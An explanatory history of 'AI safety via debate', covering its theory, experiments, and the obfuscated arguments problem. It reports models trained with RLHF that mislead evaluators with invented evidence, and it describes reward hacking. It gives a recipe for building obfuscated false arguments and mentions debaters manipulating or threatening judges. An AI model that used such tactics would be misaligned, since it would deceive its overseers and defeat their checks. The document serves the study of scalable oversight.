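# The decline and revival of AI safety via debate

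## What AI safety via debate is and what it promised in 2018

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems whose knowledge or reasoning exceeds that of the people responsible for them. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question in front of a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable model, and the judge picks the winner. The verdict can serve as the reward in training. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then researchers at OpenAI, set out the idea in the May 2018 paper *AI safety via debate*. Work on it slowed after 2020 and picked up again from about 2022, mostly at other institutions.

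### Why ratings stop working

Companies train chatbots partly on ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the training algorithm pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human raters with an AI judge. Either way, the rater's mistakes carry over into the reward used to train the model. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well by exploiting errors in the reward without doing the task any better.

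Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured the size of this effect with human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave 35 people three minutes each to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage, with the passage in front of them. After the model was trained with RLHF against a general-purpose model of human preferences, these evaluators approved its answers 9.4 percentage points more often, though the answers were hardly more correct. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Their comments pointed to cherry-picked or invented evidence, and to arguments that were consistent but false. A parallel test on computer programs had a similar result, but it is weaker evidence because the training reward only imitated human checking, by testing whether a program passed the two easiest tests. The models were small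 and the evaluators had little time, but nobody had trained the models to deceive.

An AI judge has the same weakness. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) notes that the problem gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model in training, as should be expected if last year's model supervises this year's. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving compared the problem to training a Go program only against an opponent of fixed strength. The program learns moves that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a strong player.

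Scalable oversight refers to methods for judging and training AI systems on work that their supervisors cannot check well unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two standard definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) described it as making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) described it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Debate belongs mainly under the 2022 definition because it is meant to let a judge reach correct verdicts about work that the judge could not have evaluated alone.

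### The rules

Irving came to debate through amplification, another of Christiano's proposals, in which a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, AI systems answer those, and the person assembles the result. Irving doubted that amplification would be efficient enough to compete with less safe methods. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), he described how he got from there to debate. If people cannot judge an answer, one could train a module to explain it. That explanation may also be hard to follow, so one needs another module to explain the explanation, and so on. This seemed convoluted until AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, showed how good machine learning had become at two-player games. If each module is trained to find flaws in the previous one's output, the series of modules becomes a game between two players.

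The simplest version of the game runs as follows:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They may state the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks the debater who said the most useful true thing.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss (the game is zero-sum), so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

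A single model can learn through self-play, arguing both sides so that its opponent improves as it does. Human judges are slow and expensive, so another model can learn to predict their verdicts and judge most of the training debates. After training, the user can stop at step 2 and take the answer. The theory is that a model expecting to defend its answer against a strong critic will open with the best one it has. Nobody assigns a debater the false side in this version, so both are free to defend the truth, and the hope in 2018 was that they would.

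Researchers usually measure debate against consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and responds to the judge's questions, with no opponent to contradict it. A consultant assigned a wrong answer can leave out whatever would show that the answer is wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) credits consultancy to Michael and colleagues (2023).

Irving and colleagues illustrated the game with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. A judge who likes warm weather would now choose Bali. Alice replies that the traveller can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time. Whether the passport will arrive is a much smaller question than which place makes the better holiday, and the judge had not thought of it. Bob answers that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks, which the judge can look up. If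 Alice has no reply, she resigns and Bali wins.

The dispute has narrowed from comparing two destinations to checking a processing time, leaving out most of what could be said about Alaska and Bali. This narrowing is intentional. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points, counterpoints and replies, and one debate follows a single path through it. The judge can learn something about the whole tree from that path only if both debaters are good at choosing it, so that Alice, for example, would have used a stronger objection than the passport if she had known of one. For the same reason, a debater may not change its answer halfway. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was enough to beat her original answer. The debate also doesn't end when the judge feels sure, because a judge who felt sure after the passport objection would have been wrong.

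### The bet on honesty

The proposal depends on the claim that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this is true, the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Irving and colleagues also hoped that self-play would find this strategy in practice, and that models trained through debate would be about as capable as models trained without any safety measures.

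"AI safety via debate" called the claim empirical and gave several ways it could fail. A judge might be unable to let go of a false belief, so that a debater who opens by repeating it can't be beaten. Training might also cycle, with both debaters learning honesty and forgetting how to expose lies for lack of practice, until one starts lying again and wins. The paper conceded that training a superhuman system to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. It considered rewarding both debaters for honest play, but nobody could define honesty in advance, and two debaters with a shared reward could agree on a consistent set of lies.

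A different weakness came up in Irving's 2019 interview. Suppose a debater claims that there are no black swans, when exactly one exists. The opponent can refute this in one sentence, but only after finding the swan. An honest debater who merely suspects that the claim is false has nothing to show the judge, and the rules don't guarantee that either debater can find the flaw. OpenAI's later debates between people ran into a version of this problem.

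### What the theorem covers

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, the part of computer science that classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. In this case, an algorithm H takes the place of the human judge. H runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Polynomial time is the usual mathematical stand-in for "feasible". On its own, H can solve the problems in the class P. If a single debater can give H a piece of evidence x to check, H can also solve the problems in NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to verify, like those of a sudoku.

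Now add an opponent. Alice wins if she has some statement x such that H sides with her whatever reply y Bob makes. For a question q this reads

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

or "there is an x such that for every y, H says yes". Every further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" and moves the judge up to a class at least as large, and probably larger. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof is two lines long, because a textbook result already describes PSPACE problems as alternating formulas of this kind. A debate plays the formula out as a game.

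One of the paper's examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to split her count between the lower and upper halves of the range, and her figures have to add up to seven. She correctly gives four for 0–7, but gives three for 8–15, where there are two. Bob disputes the upper half. Alice splits it into one prime in 8–11 and two in 12–15, and Bob disputes 12–15. She then claims one in 12–13 and one in 14–15. Bob disputes the last pair, and Alice has to say which of the two numbers is prime. She says 15. Until this point, the judge has only had to add. The judge now checks whether 15 is prime, finds that it is three times five, and rules against her.

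The dispute over sixteen numbers took four splits. Doubling the range adds only one more, so a dispute over all the numbers of up to 300 binary digits would take 300 splits, even though there are more such numbers than atoms in the observable universe. If Alice had said six at the start, Bob would have had no winning reply.

The result holds only if both sides play optimally. Bob won because he knew at every step which half contained the error, but knowing that required being able to count the primes, which nobody could do by brute force. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge is limited but never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues listed both assumptions among those that better theory would have to relax, and said that they did not expect real machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They concluded that supervision need not be the bottleneck.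 Later protocols, starting with *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), require the honest side to win with limited computation.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. The 2018 argument is about whether a winning strategy for the truthful side exists, but training may never find that strategy. They also doubt that future AI systems will be ahead of people mainly in raw computation, and think it more likely that these systems will have learned facts about the world that people have not. They construct learning problems that debaters could master with d mistakes under a perfect judge, but in which k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. A small rate of judging errors can therefore produce a much larger rate of wrong answers.

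A human judge would rarely be wrong about arithmetic. Research is harder to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that debate and related methods assume one person can judge each small piece of a problem clearly and correctly, but in research, experts disagree about some of those pieces.

### Digits, cats and dogs

The 2018 paper contained one machine learning experiment. Language models could not yet argue well enough, so the experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with single pixels standing in for statements. The judge was a small neural network trained to identify a digit from six randomly chosen non-black pixels, or from four in a second version. Without debaters, it was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four.

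In the debate, both players saw the whole image, while the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and each had to declare its digit in advance. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge had six (or four), and the player whose digit the judge then found more likely won. The scoring was deliberately hard on the honest player, who faced all nine possible lies for each image and lost the image if any of them worked. The honest player won 88.9% of the images with six pixels and 85.2% with four. Most of the successful lies claimed that a digit was an 8 or a 9.

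The jump from 59.4% to 88.9% became the headline figure, but it slightly overstates the benefit of debate, because the judge alone had to choose among ten digits, while in the debate it only compared two. "AI safety via debate" also reports a version in which the liar did not have to declare a digit and won if the judge chose any wrong one. In that version, which is closer to the judge's original task, the honest player won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The honest player still had an advantage, but a smaller one, so much of the benefit in the headline result came from making the liar commit to one digit.

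The debaters were also not trained. They picked their pixels with a search program that tried 10,000 continuations per move and could consult the judge directly. The experiment therefore tested whether honesty wins when both sides play close to their best with this particular judge, but not whether training would produce honest players. It provided even less evidence about debates in language with human judges. Unlike pixels, sentences can be false, misleading or too complicated to follow, and people have opinions that a debater can flatter, which a small neural network does not. The experiment also replaced debaters who think better than the judge with debaters who only see more. Many later experiments made the same substitution by using a text that the judge cannot read.

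OpenAI also built a website where people could play a similar game. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about it in ordinary language, and each may show the judge one pixel. Amodei and Irving gave an example in *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the paper. Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, arguing for a dog, says that it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice reveals. The honest player usually won these games, but they were informal, and the players were OpenAI staff.

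### The plan to test debate on people

In February 2019 Irving and his OpenAI colleague Amanda Askell published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. AI systems of the time were far from able to debate in natural language, but half of the uncertainty about debate concerned the human judge, whom researchers could study without any AI. Irving and Askell proposed to replace both AI debaters with people, find out which rules favour the truth, and apply the lessons to AI debaters once the models were good enough.

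Irving and Askell expected debate to amplify the judge's existing tendencies, good or bad. Biased judges could reach better conclusions than they would alone if they were willing to change their minds when someone pointed out the bias, but judges who enjoyed having their bias confirmed would teach the debaters to confirm it. Irving and Askell guessed that judges need a certain level of ability for debate to work, but admitted that this was only intuition and did not know whether people meet that threshold.

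So most of their questions for social scientists were about judges. They asked how good untrained people are at judging debates, and whether one can tell good judges from bad ones, ideally without already knowing the right answers. They asked whether skill at judging carries over from one subject to another and whether training can improve it. They also asked which kinds of question people answer reliably, what restrictions on the debaters would make judging easier, and whether groups judge better than individuals. They hoped to find or train "superjudges", on the model of the "superforecasters" identified in Philip Tetlock's research, who predicted world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years.

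Fair tests were hard to design. The experimenters have to know the true answer, the judge must not, and the false answer has to be plausible. The debaters need to know more than the judge, but the judge still needs something to check. The length limit must be too short for a full proof, or there would be nothing to debate. Human liars also give themselves away in ways that an AI system might not. In the cat-and-dog game, a judge could ask both players to spend fifteen seconds naming as many details of the picture as possible, and the liar would stumble. An honest win of that kind is not evidence about debate between machines. The biggest difficulty was finding debaters who are good at lying, as a trained AI system would be, because most experts have practised only telling the truth.

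A few trial debates at OpenAI showed how much the details matter. In one, on a question in theoretical computer science, the lay judge in the room believed the liar because they had misunderstood the question at the start, and the honest debater never noticed the mistake or corrected it. In the next debate, about how fast quantum computers can solve a certain class of logic problems, the judge could interrupt with questions and each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia. This time all the judges picked the honest side, including several who only read the transcript. Irving and Askell published that transcript as an illustration and told readers not to treat it as real data.

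Irving said in the interview a few weeks later that nobody on the project had experience running experiments on people. The researchers could not rule out eventually needing tens of thousands of participants and tens of millions of short interactions. They also argued that a clear failure would be valuable, because they would learn that debate did not work with human judges while there was still time to switch to another method.

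## The human experiments at OpenAI and the obfuscated arguments problem

OpenAI began testing debate with people in 2019. Irving hired Beth Barnes, who had been research assistant to DeepMind's chief scientist, and in the second half of that year the two of them worked on it with Christiano and Long Ouyang in a team called Reflection-Humans. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes their work over those six months. Barnes and Christiano continued through 2020 with a new group of helpers and published their conclusions that December in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020).

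### How the debates ran

Two people who understood a physics problem argued about its answer. One defended the correct answer and had to be honest throughout, while the other defended a wrong one. The judge knew little physics and had to work out which answer was correct. Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but hardly any mathematics. A typical one asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a big air bubble inside it melts. (It stays the same.)

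The team had also tried questions about a text that the debaters could read in full but the judge could see only in short quotes. They preferred physics questions because the judge then had to cope with unfamiliar concepts rather than missing text. To make sure the judges they recruited online lacked an understanding of physics, Barnes and Christiano eventually screened them, accepting people who got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics problem wrong.

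The team originally planned to collect many verdicts and compare them statistically with how often judges were right before reading anything and after reading a single explanation, which might be correct or incorrect. They gave this up, partly because online workers rushed through the task. But debates also failed with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each one and could talk to the debaters. Barnes and colleagues therefore set a much higher standard, under which judges should be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes, and everyone involved should have the sense that lying is a fundamentally worse strategy.

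### Tricks and countermeasures

The team repeatedly ran debates, looked at how the dishonest debater was winning, and wrote a rule against that tactic.

In the earliest format, the debaters took turns writing free text of up to 350 characters, and the dishonest side won by being evasive. In a debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, then asked their own question to take over the conversation. A more attentive judge would not have solved this. Barnes told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, that someone listening to two physicists who each say the other has made a mistake can't tell which complaint to follow up.

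The remedy was a fixed structure:

1. Both debaters simultaneously support their position with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters.
2. Each objects to parts of the other's argument, again in at most 250 characters.
3. Each decides which objections to concede and which to challenge.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round.
5. When no challenged objection remains, or the debate reaches its maximum depth, the judge decides the last round. Its winner wins the whole debate.

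The team required both sides to make their own case because it had noticed that honest debaters did worse when they could only attack their opponent's framing of the problem.

The new structure made a different trick easier. Debaters had too few characters to define their terms precisely, so the dishonest debater could decide later what they had meant. One argued that when the air escapes from a floating iceberg, "its displacement increases" (it pushes aside more water), so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water doesn't have to spill over, because the air has stopped displacing any. If "the iceberg" includes the air, an increase would make the water spill over, but the displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning helped defend the part of the argument being challenged.

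The countermeasure was cross-examination. Barnes had wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need, which was impossible. Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, suggested questioning a version of the debater that has not seen what happened next. With an AI debater, one can save a copy when it makes a statement and question the copy later. When asked whether "the iceberg" includes the air, the copy cannot predict which answer will help its case. If it answers "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it answers "ice and air", the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If it gives different answers to repeated questioning, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. The judge sees only the parts of the cross-examination that a debater quotes.

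In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. Human debaters can't be copied, so the team let players go back and replay a debate when an answer surprised them, which required good faith. They also designed a version with teams of two, in which a partner who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered the question.

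Other tricks led to further rules, which Barnes and Christiano list with the problems they were meant to solve. A dishonest debater could make several true claims that together suggested something false, leaving no single claim to attack, so the rules let debaters argue about whether the claims together supported the answer. Arguments over whether a badly phrased claim was "true" were unproductive, so judges instead picked the better of two answers to a question.

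A dishonest debater could also stall by returning to the same pointless question. To prevent this, debaters had to give up a small part of their score to choose the subject of the next round. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is will give up points a few times and win them back by exposing it, while a dishonest debater attacking a sound argument will keep losing points without finding a mistake.

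Probability estimates needed a separate rule because scoring debates as simple wins rewarded exaggeration. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true and the dishonest debater says 99.99%, the exaggerated figure will look better than the honest one 98 times in 100. Barnes and Christiano replaced simple wins with a scoring rule under which debaters do best, on average, by stating the probabilities they actually believe.

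It is hard to say how well the new rules worked, because neither of the 2020 reports gives win rates under them. Barnes told AXRP that the team thought it had fixed the ambiguity and the failure to focus on the right point. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* (August 2020), she asked for people who were good at physics and deception to play against trained honest debaters, in front of judges who had five minutes for the final round. She expected an honest debater to win if they understood why their answer was right and had practised a little.

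### The flaw nobody can find

Four months later she and Christiano reported a trick they had no rule against. An early case had come up in 2019, when Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water further. She was sure that without friction both had to squirt equally far, because otherwise they could be used to build a perpetual motion machine. But as the dishonest debater, she could use Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and so squirted further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the mistake, even though she had written the argument herself.

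An obfuscated argument is a false argument of many steps whose flaw neither debater can locate. Suppose the dishonest debater supports a false answer with a 100-step argument. Ninety-nine steps are true, one is false, and the conclusion depends on all of them. Both debaters know the answer is wrong, so they know there is a false step, but neither knows which one. The judge has time to check only one step.

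The honest debater has to choose that step and can only guess. In 99 cases out of 100 the judge checks a true step, finds nothing wrong and sides with the liar. Repeatedly halving the argument, as in the 2018 example about counting primes, doesn't help either. It worked for the primes because Bob knew each time which half contained the error. Here the honest debater has to guess at each of the seven cuts needed to get from 100 steps to one, and the chance of getting every guess right is again about one in a hundred. The rule that debaters give up points to choose the next subject now hurts the honest side, which rarely wins those points back.

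Now suppose that all 100 steps are true, but a dishonest opponent insists that there is a mistake somewhere. A judge who checks one step will find it true 100% of the time when the argument is sound and 99% of the time when it isn't. If the judge began at even odds, they should still think there is a 49.7% chance of a flaw. After ten checks that find no false step, the chance is still about 47%. To have a 90% chance of catching a false step, the judge would have to check 90 of them, and then there is little point in holding a debate.

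*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) derives the same result in a formal model, where the honest side has to check every part if exactly one is wrong and neither side knows which. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), describes the honest opponent as reduced to "random guessing".

A judge can reasonably side with the liar, because a strong debater's failure to name a mistake is normally good evidence that there isn't one. Debate depends on this inference, since the judge sees only one path through the argument. The 2019 rules told judges to assume that obvious objections would have come up. In Irving's retelling for 80,000 Hours, the honest debater calls the argument mush with a flaw in it somewhere. The liar asks, "Where is the flaw?" and says that a good opponent could point to it. If judges learned to ignore this reply,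 a liar could defeat any long, correct argument by claiming that it contained a mistake too hard to find.

### How to build one

Such arguments matter because debaters can make them deliberately, and Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for doing so. A debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. The claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to help the debater's case if everyone accepts it. The debater argues that the claim is true and that their answer follows from it, then supports both of these points in the same way, and keeps going. They end up either defending something true or holding a collection of false claims that nobody has challenged, from which they can easily argue for a false answer.

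The recipe can be stated exactly in formal logic. Let F be the false conclusion, and let A be a statement that, as far as either debater knows, is as likely to be true as false. The dishonest debater claims that A is true and that A implies F. If A is false, the first claim is false, and if A is true, the second is false, because a true statement cannot imply a false one. Exactly one of the two claims is false, since logicians count "A implies F" as true whenever A is false. The debater can then support each claim with two more in the same way, using a new statement like A each time. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, one of which is false, and the dishonest debater knows no better than anyone else which one it is.

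A related example shows how someone can know that a flaw exists without being able to find it. RSA-2048 is a very large product of two primes. Computers can quickly show that such a number isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that RSA-2048 has prime factors picks a number X and claims that there are none below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but reliably saying which would amount to factoring the number.

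Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate, since a judge could learn to be suspicious of arguments that rely on a proof about factoring. They were more worried about the physics questions because, as far as they could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments that looked like honest ones for every question they had been studying. Honest arguments were also long and fragile. In two they mapped out, less than half of the argument already took about 30 claims. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a final claim to favour the honest side, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

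The evidence that obfuscated arguments work in practice is thinner than the result's later influence might suggest. Barnes told AXRP that the researchers hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" that they do. The researchers had written some of these arguments, reviewed them and concluded that a practised debater could generally produce them, but they had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. Barnes could imagine an honest debater in mechanics noticing that an argument looked suspicious, because arguments from energy are usually simpler than arguments from forces. In quantum physics, she would have had no idea what a reasonable argument looked like. She was pessimistic herself but did not think that other people should necessarily be convinced. The logical construction shows that obfuscated arguments exist, but it was still unknown how often a trained model would find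 them or how often they would fool a judge.

### What was left of the 2018 promise

In the PSPACE theorem of Irving and colleagues, the debaters have unlimited computing power, so they can always find the false step. Nobody expected real models to have that power, but the hope was that they would have internal shortcuts for problems that would take exponentially many steps to spell out, and that they could spell out just the disputed part for the judge.

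Barnes and Christiano now called this hope overly optimistic. If the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can trust only conclusions that the debater could have verified with that power. The judge can no longer trust an enormous argument after checking one small part of it. In complexity theory terms, limiting the debaters to polynomial time reduces the class of problems debate can decide from PSPACE to MA (Merlin-Arthur), the problems for which a judge who may use random numbers can check a complete proof of manageable length.

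The loss matters because experts often know things that they cannot prove to a layperson step by step. A physicist may be right to feel 90% sure of an answer after solving hundreds of similar problems. To justify the answer in a debate, the physicist has to turn that experience into a chain of simple claims, and it may not help the physicist find an error in someone else's chain. Barnes concluded that debate would be "significantly less powerful than we were hoping".

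Barnes and Christiano credit Irving and others with pointing out years earlier that the best moves in a debate might be too hard to compute. The black swan from Irving's 2019 interview is an example. The experiments then showed that a dishonest debater can often create this situation on purpose, in ordinary language.

A judge can still trust an argument if it is short enough for random checks to find a flaw, or if it fails only when many of its steps are false. Suppose a 100-step argument fails only when at least 30 steps are false. If it did fail, ten random checks would find a false step about 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions do not rest on either kind of argument.

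They thought that the problem also limits iterated amplification, which applies Christiano's question-splitting method repeatedly. In each round, a new model learns to imitate the person and the AI assistants working together, then becomes the assistant for the next round. Eventually a single model imitates a huge tree of people answering each other's subquestions. The counterpart of an obfuscated argument is a way of splitting the question that includes subquestions the model can't answer. Such a tree can look the same as a good one from the top, and telling them apart may require expanding the whole tree. In 2026 Irving extended the point to every method of scalable oversight, including constitutional AI, in which a model judges outputs against written principles. He thought that any of them had a good chance of running into the problem once humans could no longer reliably supervise the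 models.

### Partial remedies

One reader of the December post suggested that both debaters write out their complete arguments at the start and then quote from each other's. This stops a debater from inventing support during the debate, and Barnes and Christiano thought real debates would probably look similar. But it works only if the argument is short enough to write down, so it can't handle problems beyond MA. With enough computing power to check every step, a model trained to imitate a human checker could read both arguments, and no debate would be needed.

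Another idea was to ban arguments that look obfuscated, but in the physics examples the honest arguments were also long and depended on many steps. The rules could instead require debaters to give the reasons that actually convinced them. An honest debater may have relied on intuition, though, and would still have to replace it with an explicit argument that a layperson can follow.

The debaters could also argue about whether an argument is suspicious. The honest side might be right about that and still lose, because its reason could be that a particular approach to a physics problem tends to get messy, which people learn from solving many problems and can't easily demonstrate. In the debate about the pipes, the judge could have preferred the perpetual motion argument because it was simpler. Barnes and colleagues did not want to rely on judges doing this, because a judge can't weigh two large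 arguments against each other in an unfamiliar field.

Christiano's more ambitious idea, known as learning the prior or imitative generalisation, was to check the intuitions themselves. Barnes explained it to AXRP with pictures of dogs. If every husky in the training data is standing in snow, a neural network may learn that snow means husky. Imitative generalisation would search for written instructions that help people label the training pictures correctly and that people also judge plausible. "Grey, fluffy and wolf-like" would meet both requirements, while "has snow in it" would fit the training pictures but seem implausible. A debater could then appeal to a rule of thumb that people had already checked, without going through all the evidence for it again. The difficulty is writing down everything a powerful model has learned in a form that people can understand and that is as easy to train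 as a neural network. Barnes said they had no version that seemed likely to work.

Later theoretical work returned to the problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses it most directly, changing the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw in an argument. Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that there was still no good solution. He recalled that the team had quickly found and fixed one problem after another in the experiments until they found this one and "stuck on that one". He also said that he had not fully understood obfuscated arguments until a couple of years before the interview, although he was one of the people who had raised the general difficulty before 2020 and had commented on drafts of the December post.

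## Why work on debate slowed after 2020

Barnes and colleagues counted four main researchers on OpenAI's debate project in late 2019, and by the end of 2020 only Barnes and Christiano were left. By April 2021 Irving and Christiano had left the company. Barnes was still there, but she told AXRP that month, "I'm not actually working on debate anymore." This describes only one team in the field, but that team had run the experiments with people.

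OpenAI does not appear to have announced that it was stopping work on debate. The closest thing to a recorded decision is another remark by Barnes in the same interview, where she said the team had looked at its last result and was "sufficiently convinced that this is a limitation that we're going to move on".

### The unsolved problem

The limitation was the obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes's remark makes the best documented cause of the slowdown. But she also called the finding "really not very solid" and hoped someone else would test whether people can tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones. It seems odd to leave a line of research because of a result one considers shaky.

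Barnes's reasons for studying debate explain why the work slowed. She said that she mostly did not expect anyone to train AI systems by debate, and she thought Christiano did not either. They expected to use something closer to amplification, and studied debate because it was easier to think about and much easier to test with people. Acting out an amplification tree with thirty questions takes thirty people, none of whom are allowed to know what the others are doing, while a debate takes two debaters and a judge. Barnes reasoned that if a liar could win a debate, amplification probably had a corresponding problem. She said the detailed rules were in one sense "basically totally irrelevant". They were useful for showing which problems a rule change could fix and which were more fundamental. Once the team had found a fundamental problem, more debates with people were less useful.

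Irving, who had always been more inclined to use debate itself, kept working on it after the same result led Barnes and Christiano to stop. *16 - Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (Filan, 2022), an AXRP interview from July 2022, opens with the question "What happened to AI Safety via Debate?" Irving replied, "I'm still doing that stuff." He mentioned the obstacle that Barnes and Christiano had not known how to get past, but thought it was still early and that most of the major uncertainties remained open.

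### Ngo's optimism and Yudkowsky's objection

Other researchers mostly heard the result presented as bad news. An issue of the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest by Rohin Shah of DeepMind, was titled *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate*. But in January 2021 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher whom Barnes and Christiano had thanked for helpful conversations, published nine reasons for thinking debate was probably the most exciting direction in the field.

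Two of the nine answered the negative result directly. Ngo pointed out that the physics puzzles were designed to be counterintuitive and sometimes confuse people with doctorates in physics. Someone who can solve such a puzzle one way often can't assess a different solution. No top physicist had yet studied the transcripts, and a few weeks of practice might be enough to learn to refute the misleading arguments. The debaters also couldn't make predictions and check them. Ngo observed that people had argued for thousands of years and learned little outside mathematics, then learned a great deal once they began testing predictions as well. An argument that an AI system will do something harmful should have consequences that somebody can check.

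Ngo also replied that Barnes and Christiano expected too much. They wanted a method that would draw out everything a model knows. Ngo doubted that this was possible even with a cooperative human, since so much of what people know is intuition. He thought a method that reliably drew out part of a model's knowledge would still be useful, since preventing a catastrophe only requires learning enough of the truth to notice it coming.

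Much of the disagreement is about whether safety requires learning everything the model knows. Barnes told AXRP that learning all of it would be sufficient, because one could then ask whether the model was deceiving anyone, but she was less sure that it was necessary. If it isn't, obfuscated arguments limit what debate can be used for, and there is still a good deal left to study.

Ngo also thought that debate would make models more useful. Models like GPT-3 contained a lot of knowledge, but it was hard to get specific answers out of them, and debate might extract those answers with less human effort. He counted this in debate's favour because a safety method that also improves the product is easier to adopt. Filan raised the same point with Irving in 2022 as a worry, since making models more useful might speed up the development of dangerous systems. Irving agreed that the risk was real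 and said he had chosen to accept it.

Ngo also cited the theory of the cognitive scientists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier that people evolved explicit reasoning mainly to win arguments. He argued that if reasoning can discover truths about the world despite that origin, debate may favour the truth even when the training incentives are somewhat wrong.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that this account of evolution seemed obviously false. He argued that producing a better kind of argument brings no advantage until listeners can be swayed by it, so the ability to recognise good arguments must have spread first, for some reason other than winning them. If arguments were only for winning, nothing would explain why the ones people find convincing can be used to build a spaceship. An amendment to Ngo's post explains that, on Sperber and Mercer's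 view, people also use reason to evaluate what others tell them. This correction barely weakens Ngo's conclusion, because if people evolved to recognise good arguments, they have the ability a judge needs.

Yudkowsky's second point was more damaging. He imagined an AI system that produces sentences, and a person who rates each one from 1 to 100 for how valuable it seems. Human judgement developed to withstand persuasion by other humans, so we should expect it to fail against a system that searches for persuasive sentences much harder than any human could.

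He supported this with some simple statistics. Let V be the true quality of an argument, U its quality as the judge sees it, and D the judge's error, so that

U = V + D.

Suppose an argument's rating is the sum of its true quality, V, and the judge's error, D, which are independent and follow bell curves centered on zero. If their variances are equal, an argument rated 3 will have an average true quality of 1.5, and the other 1.5 will be error. If the variance of the error is ten times as large, an argument rated 11 will have an average true quality of 1 and an error of 10. The top-rated argument is still likely to be better than average, but much worse than its rating suggests. The gap grows if the judge is much less reliable about some kinds of argument than others, because a search for the highest rating will then favor the kinds that the judge gets most wrong.

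The objection is strongest against a system that argues alone, because an opponent who points out the error can bring D down again. But both debaters are searching for whatever persuades the judge, so if the judge also tends to believe false rebuttals, the second debater will be searching for the judge's weaknesses too.

Barnes discussed the same worry on the AXRP podcast that April. She suggested keeping statements short, banning some kinds of rhetoric, using separate monitors to detect suspicious persuasion, and stopping training before debaters learned to make the most persuasive arguments possible. She also raised a worse possibility, that a debater might ignore the question and threaten the judge. She was not confident that these measures would be enough, but she said that if people don't favour the truth even slightly when two equally matched debaters argue, no other method of supervision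 looked promising either.

By 2022 Irving thought that the judge should speak during the debate, to ask questions and to reveal misunderstandings while they could still be corrected. Filan objected that this would teach the debaters how to manipulate the judge. Irving answered that he would not feel very safe if his only protection from a strong, malicious debater was its poor understanding of people. He thought honesty had to be the best way to play the game. He still wanted to find out by experiment whether it was, so his answer doesn't refute Yudkowsky.

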